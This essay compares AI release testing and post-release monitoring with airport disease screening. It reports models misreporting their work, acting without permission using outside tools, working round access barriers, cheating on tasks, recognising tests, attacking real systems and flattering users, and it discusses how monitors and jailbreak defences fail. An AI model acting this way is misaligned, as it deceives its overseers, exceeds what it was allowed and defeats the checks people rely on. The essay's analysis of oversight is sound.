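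One release decision also covers millions of identical copies. An airport check with a sensitivity of 30% stops about 30 of every 100 infected travellers. A model test with the same sensitivity has a 30% chance of stopping every copy of a dangerous model, and otherwise stops none. Both stop the same share on average, but catching one dangerous model prevents far more harm than stopping one infected passenger, which justifies spending far more on the test.

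Copies of a model can also affect one another. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli points out that testing agents one at a time can't always predict how a group will behave, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. This makes a pre-release test of one copy alone less valuable.

A developer can retrain a model that fails and test it again, whereas an infected passenger at the airport can only wait to recover. If the retraining removes the cause of the problem, testing has led to a safer model as well as stopping the release of a dangerous one. But Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warns in the same collection that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying fault.

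Retesting can undo most of a gate's benefit. Take the test from the first example, and suppose that a developer makes superficial changes after each failure and tries up to three times. If each attempt is a fresh draw, the chance that a dangerous model eventually passes is:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Nearly every harmless model passes too, and the risk after a pass is 8.9%, only slightly below the 10% before any test. Real results would vary less between attempts, since a good test should catch the same fault again. Developers can also keep some tests out of training. OpenAI built two of Astra's alignment tests after it had finished training the model. Half of its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

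Models also vary in how dangerous they are, whereas a traveller either has the virus or doesn't. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message and looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work without the usual instructions about when to ask for approval, Astra caused an unintended harmful outcome 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for Sol. Those are large improvements, but they don't show how low the rates must be for a model to be safe. A pass or fail result is therefore less useful for a model than for a traveller, because it treats a model just under the threshold like one far below it. The detailed results are more useful, because a developer can match the safeguards to them.

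Without a natural threshold for acceptable risk, developers may judge a model by comparing it with others. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

A developer that tests its own model earns money if the model passes, whereas a border officer gains nothing by letting in an infected passenger. This conflict of interest makes pre-release testing less valuable as a safeguard. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such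 as pausing development. That discretion could let a dangerous model through when its result is close to the threshold, even if the test itself is good. The scores cover only what companies had promised in writing by late 2025. Their practice may be better or worse, and some have since changed their rules.

Finally, one miss could be catastrophic. One more infected arrival often matters little, but some of the harms that developers test for, such as help with a biological weapon, could be irreversible. That makes each catch more valuable and makes a pass much less reassuring. Suppose that ten models pass and that their risks are independent. The chance that at least one is dangerous is:

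- 65% with no test (1 − 0.90¹⁰)
- 45% after one test, at 5.8% each
- 29% after two tests with unrelated errors, at 3.3% each

A dangerous model will not necessarily cause a catastrophe. But the numbers resemble those for countries that tried to keep Covid-19 out altogether. There, even a check that caught a fair share of infected travellers tended to miss one of the first few. Stelling and colleagues add that aviation and similar industries learned from their accidents, and that AI developers may have less chance to do so if the first accident is irreversible.

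### Releases that tests have changed

The nearest thing to a border check's yield is a count of releases that a developer delayed, restricted or changed because of test results.

The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 28 September that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* described the decision as a delay and quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's next Astra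 release was GPT-6.2, in November.

Tests have led OpenAI to add safeguards more often than to stop a release. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biological and chemical capability, which activated the safeguards for that level, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company encrypted saved versions of the model, isolated it more strictly, monitored all its tool use and paused any internal work that didn't yet meet the new rules. At first, it also limited its own staff's use of the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations first, then to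 paying ChatGPT users within days. A few days gives problems little time to appear, so the staged release may have added little protection.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a smaller example. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that after tests found the model less resistant to jailbreaks, OpenAI changed which high-risk requests it refuses. OpenAI also reported that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, though it may be much milder. Mowshowitz also argues that similar scores from one model to the next can hide a decline in safety, because newer models recognise tests more often and take on harder work.

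All four cases come from one company, though Anthropic also changed its defences after AISI's earlier tests.

These cases show that tests can change what a developer does, even when a launch is weeks away. But a yield can't be calculated from them, because nobody outside the companies knows how many versions they tested, and nobody has confirmed that the models in question would have done serious harm. Baronchelli, who supports OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1, says the published information doesn't show how likely that model was to cause harm. These models are comparable to the travellers whom airport staff picked out for a closer look, most of whom turned out not to be infected.

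With ability tests, it is also harder to say what counts as a case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers use these tests to decide whether to restrict or delay a model, although the tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. Astra's hacking ability is real, but the danger to the public also depends on who can use the model and whether the safeguards hold.

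Even with a proper yield, we would not know how much risk remains after a model passes. A good test of mostly safe models can produce the same yield as a poor test of mostly dangerous ones, as in the example of the two imaginary airports.

### Why nobody knows the real sensitivity

Calculating sensitivity requires a count of the dangerous models that passed. Infected travellers eventually fell ill and saw a doctor, but there is no equivalent diagnosis for a dangerous model. It may do nothing harmful for months because nobody has asked it to, or because its safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues note that many safeguards are too new to have a track record, so a lack of harm could be due to a safe model, effective safeguards or luck.

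Public records of AI incidents don't show how much risk remains after a model passes. Many rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones.

Specificity is just as hard to measure. A laboratory test can show whether an airport alarm was correct, but when a developer withholds a model, the public never uses it and nobody finds out whether it would have been harmless. Even a good estimate for one generation of models might not hold for the next, since newer models may recognise tests that older ones did not.

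Researchers could get a partial answer by planting faults. They would train some models to have a known dangerous tendency, mix them with ordinary ones and ask testers who don't know which is which to find them. If the testers caught 15 of 20, their sensitivity would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. Training 20 such models would be expensive, and the result would still be very uncertain. Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

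Another method is to count faults instead of models, using a technique that epidemiologists apply to incomplete disease registers. Suppose that two teams test the same model separately. One finds ten faults, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If that is its success rate for all faults, its eight finds imply a total of:

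8 / 0.40 = 20

Together the teams found 14 different faults, so about six remain. This estimate is reliable only if the teams' misses are unrelated. If both tend to find the same easy faults, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. It also leaves out faults that neither team could have found, such as behaviour that disappears whenever the model detects a test.

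## What does monitoring after release add?

Monitoring can find faults that a pre-release test missed, but usually only after they have affected someone. Its value depends on how much harm the first few failures do and how fast the developer can respond. Health agencies face the same trade-off with travellers. The CDC stopped checking arrivals for symptoms of Covid-19 in September 2020, and a year later it began testing a sample of arrivals without holding anyone.

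### Testing travellers without stopping them

The CDC's Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance programme looks for new virus variants and does not try to catch every infected passenger. Friedman, Morfino and Ernst (2025), who work for the CDC and the two companies that run the programme with it, describe its first three years in *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program*.

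Passengers at certain airports volunteer to swab their noses twice and answer a short survey anonymously, then continue on their way. The CDC explains that a laboratory combines one swab from each of several passengers and runs a PCR test on the mixture. If the result is positive, the laboratory tests those passengers' samples individually and reads the genetic sequence of any virus it finds.

The programme also tests aircraft wastewater, since infected passengers leave traces of a virus when they use the toilet or wash their hands. Testing the wastewater from a single plane can link a variant to the country the flight came from without any effort by the passengers, as Morfino, Bart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aircraft Wastewater Surveillance for Early Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*.

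| | September–November 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | January–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airports | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Volunteers in a typical week | 535 | 1,217 | 6,320 | 7,249 |
| Countries they came from | 1 | 43 | 123 | 143 |
| Wastewater samples in the period | 0 | 89 | 417 | 783 |

By January 2026 the programme had tested more than a million volunteers and 2,600 samples of aircraft wastewater, according to the CDC (2026).

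The volunteers are a small share of all arrivals, but a small share can be enough. Suppose that one arriving traveller in 10,000 carries a new variant, that volunteers are typical of other travellers and that the swabs detect every carrier who volunteers. With 7,249 volunteers a week, the chance of finding the variant in the first week is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^7,249 ≈ 52%

After four weeks, the chance that the programme has found at least one carrier is about 94%. One is enough for a warning, even though the programme would still have missed nearly all the carriers and would be useless for keeping them out.

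### How early were the warnings?

The programme's longest lead so far was for a Covid-19 variant called BA.3.2. Shakya, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the dates in *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2*. A passenger from the Netherlands tested positive for the variant in San Francisco on 27 June 2025. It was found in ordinary American sewage on 11 November, and the first American patient was reported on 5 January 2026, more than six months after the airport swab.

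That was early for the United States, but South African scientists had found the variant in a sample from November 2024. It also spread slowly, making up only 0.55% of the American sequences collected between December and mid-March, so this case is a weak test of whether officials could have used the extra months.

The programme's lead was shorter in other cases. It published sequences of a new influenza strain, H3N2 subclade K, seven days before anyone else. In 2023, it was not the first in the country to detect the Covid-19 variant BA.2.86. *Early Identification of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2.86 Variant* describes a traveller who gave a swab at Dulles airport on 10 August and whose infection the laboratory confirmed on 20 August. But according to *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.2.86*, a patient had taken a test at an ordinary health care facility on 3 August,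 and that case became public on 17 August.

Surveillance can also collect too few samples to find anything new. *A Pilot Surveillance Program to Identify Emerging SARS-CoV-2 Variants in International Travelers* (Foote, Bouchard and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a pilot that California ran at San Francisco airport in 2021. Of 892,558 arriving passengers, 19,008 signed up, 5,038 had a test result and 33 tested positive. The laboratory sequenced ten samples, and all were Delta, which was already the most common variant in California.

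A monitoring method that works for one virus may work poorly for another. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports on air sampling. The share of samples containing influenza A rose and fell with national cases (a correlation of 0.86). The Covid-19 virus was in 98.3% of samples, and its levels did not correlate significantly with the other measures. When nearly every sample is positive, another positive is little help in judging how common the disease is, although sequencing can still show which variants are in the air.

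### How developers watch a released model

Developers and outsiders have four main ways to watch a model after its release:

- Automated checks. Software scans conversations or an agent's actions for signs of trouble. It can block an action or record it for later.
- Investigation of misuse. Staff look at everything an account has done, because a series of harmless-looking questions can add up to a plan.
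- Incident reports. Users, customers or other companies describe what went wrong.
- Outside retesting. People who don't work for the developer test the released model, and can repeat the tests as new methods of attack appear.

The fullest survey of this work in the United States is Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories, shown here with invented examples.

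| Category | What it measures | Problem it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | An update makes a model misreport its tools' results |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | A filter stops working on some servers |
| Human factors | The quality of people's interactions with the system | A chatbot flatters its users |
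| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | A new jailbreak spreads online |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | A hospital's chatbot keeps records longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | Many lonely users come to depend on a chatbot |

Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lacked trusted standards for nearly all of this, and that it was often unclear what to measure. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the survey, highlights methods for detecting deceptive behaviour as one of the gaps. Incident databases each use their own criteria, and one workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Another did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

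Information is also split between companies. A developer may not know what its customers do with a model unless they tell the developer, and a customer can see what a model did but not how it works inside. An employer may not know when an employee uses a chatbot through a personal account.

Rao and colleagues surveyed practitioners' opinions and did not test any monitoring method. The survey is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show what share of failures monitoring catches.

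### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Most automated checks read what a model writes, including its written reasoning, so they work less well if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

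Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did when one of Anthropic's monitors reviewed Mythos 5's attack on real systems.

A monitor can instead inspect the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Anthropic's researchers have made progress translating this activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on such tools on its released models. But Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now they are best used as a second check alongside a monitor that reads text. If the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes, together they could catch noticeably more than either alone.

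### Retesting by outsiders

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company publishes every result but keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The reports on the three models are dated within a week of each other in November. A customer could use these results to choose between the models, whereas each developer's own report uses different tests.

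Retesting finds some faults that an earlier test missed, but a released model can still detect a test. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated far less when its instructions mentioned a benchmark, so a low cheating rate on any benchmark may understate how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

Outside testing can also involve far more people. In Gray Swan's latest competition, which ran for 12 days in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Even against the most resistant model, 0.3% succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made 300 against that model would have a 59% chance of at least one success.

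Some of this work can be automated. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards, and in October it said it had met its goal of building an automated attacker at least as good as all of them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the comparison used the filters that guard against help with biological weapons. A developer could run such a system against a released model every day, though it may miss the same weaknesses that its builders miss.

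### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one well-documented case, monitoring after release found a problem that tests had missed, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

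| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Its experts had discussed sycophancy before, though those who tried this update worried more about its tone and style.

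The fault probably came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the signal may have rewarded flattery. The trial had the same weakness, because its measures of success included those ratings.

OpenAI had good test results and released the update despite a few experts' unease. It later called this the wrong decision. The good results had led it to discount a correct warning, which is the kind of false reassurance that the medical studies looked for in patients.

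The reversal was quick:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began the release, and finished it the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of watching early use and users' feedback, OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem.
- Monday 28 April: It began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI made the first repair about two days after completing the release, and withdrew the update within about five days of its first appearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it back that day.

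ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), so a few days were enough to expose many people. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had endorsed delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice.

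Monitoring worked quickly here because the fault was common and anyone could see it in an ordinary reply. OpenAI also ran the model on its own computers and had an earlier version ready. A fault that appeared once in 10 million conversations would not have produced many complaints in a weekend.

### How many failures happen before a monitor finds one?

In the earlier example, a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and its model fails dangerously in about one in 10 million of them, or about ten times a day. A monitor that catches one failure in ten would find about one a day, and on average nine failures would happen before the first catch.

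The failures don't stop at the first catch, because the developer needs time to investigate and make a repair. Let *m* be the share of failures the monitor catches, *f* the number of failures a day and *d* the number of days from the first catch to the repair. The expected number of failures before the repair is then roughly:

1/*m* + *f* × *d*

If the repair takes five days, this gives 1/0.1 + 10 × 5 = 60 failures. Without a monitor, there would be 3,650 failures in a year if nobody else noticed them. So even a monitor that misses nine failures in ten could prevent more than 98% of the year's harm, if the repair works.

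In this example, a quicker repair would help more than a better monitor. Doubling the share that the monitor catches lowers the total from 60 to 55, while cutting the repair time from five days to two lowers it to 30.

These numbers are tolerable if each failure does limited, reversible harm, such as a wrong refund, and if failures are frequent enough for the monitor to catch one soon. If the model instead failed once in 10 billion conversations, it would fail once every 100 days, and the monitor would take 1,000 days on average to catch the first failure. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

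The formula also shows when monitoring comes too late. Since *m* can't exceed 100%, 1/*m* can't fall below one, so at least one failure always happens before monitoring catches the problem. If a single failure could help someone release a dangerous virus, finding it afterwards might prevent a second attack but not the first. The developer of a downloaded model sees none of its use and can't repair or recall the copies, so monitoring can't limit the failures.

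A live monitor that blocks actions before they take effect is different because it screens every action, so its sensitivity matters as much as a border check's. A monitor that catches 10% of failures would let the first failure through nine times out of ten.

False alarms make this harder. Even a very accurate monitor, one that wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 100,000, would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day for each real failure it caught. Staff would have to read every alarm to find the real one, or use another AI model to sort them and accept that it would discard some real ones. The practitioners in Rao and colleagues' survey also doubted that human reviewers could keep up as services grow.

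### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer widens access only if monitoring finds nothing serious among the first users. The table shows a staged release of the same model, which fails once in 10 million conversations, with the same monitor, which catches one failure in ten.

| Share of users with access | Failures a day | Days until a 95% chance of a catch | Failures by then | Further failures during a five-day repair |
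|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 300 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 3 | 30 | 50 |

In every row, 30 failures occur before the monitor is likely to catch one, because it needs the same number of chances however slowly they come. A small first stage reduces the harm done during the repair, but it does little to help find a rare fault unless the developer is willing to wait most of a year.

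Staged release is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If the model failed once in 10,000 conversations, a release to 1% of users would produce 100 failures on the first day, and the monitor would catch about ten. If the repair took five days, there would be about 500 failures in that time, compared with 50,000 after a full release. A stage of a few days, like the one for GPT-6 Astra, may therefore be long enough to find common faults but is far too short to find rare ones.

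The first users also need to resemble later ones, and approved partners' behaviour is a poor guide to how the public will misuse a model. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to let interested users try some models early and give feedback. These volunteers might notice odd behaviour, but people who enjoy testing software may differ from people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

OpenAI had in effect already run a small first stage with GPT-4o, and its users liked the update. Including more users or running it for longer might not have helped, because OpenAI was not measuring flattery. For a first stage to keep a bad update from wider release, the developer has to decide beforehand what to measure and which results would stop that release.

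### Legal duties to monitor and report

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to gathering information about them after release and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health.

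California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, focuses on disclosure. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law doesn't prescribe how a developer should monitor its models.

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state some means of checking their claims, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. The law is partly meant to collect evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

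The law's definitions give some reason for that concern. They deal mainly with death, injury and catastrophic harm, so a developer might not have to report a model that broke into a company's systems without hurting anyone. The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic found its earliest break-in about seven months after it happened, and a 15-day limit would not have brought that report forward.

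Doctors in many countries must report certain diseases, but they can report only the patients who come to them. Similarly, a duty to report AI incidents yields useful numbers only if somebody is looking for incidents.

### Privacy, cost and incentives

Monitoring conversations means reading things that people may have told nobody else. Rao and colleagues cite language models in therapy apps as an example. They also note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that contracts with business customers may forbid sharing too. Removing names doesn't always help, since the times and details of an agent's actions can reveal who its user is.

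The CDC's traveller programme largely avoids this problem by keeping its volunteers anonymous. It can do this because it doesn't need to find anyone again. Some AI monitoring can work the same way. Anthropic's tool Clio, for instance, reports patterns across many conversations. But a pattern across thousands of people may not reveal the one person planning an attack, and stopping that person requires knowing which account to close. More privacy therefore usually means less detail, and developers have to decide which harms are serious enough to justify a closer look.

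Cost is also an obstacle. Companies need computing power to run the monitors and trained people to review what they flag, and participants in the NIST workshops reported difficulty hiring such reviewers. A large developer can spread the expense over many millions of users, while a small company that builds a product on someone else's model may have nobody to do the work.

Developers also have reasons not to monitor closely. The company that monitors most carefully will find the most incidents, so its model may appear more dangerous than those of competitors that keep poor records. If the deadline for reporting an incident starts at discovery, developers have another reason to avoid finding it. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure among the barriers to monitoring, along with administrative burden and the low priority companies give to sharing information.

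Outsiders with access to a company's records could reduce this problem. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents. They would have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If only Anthropic does this, its published record may look worse than its competitors' for that reason alone.
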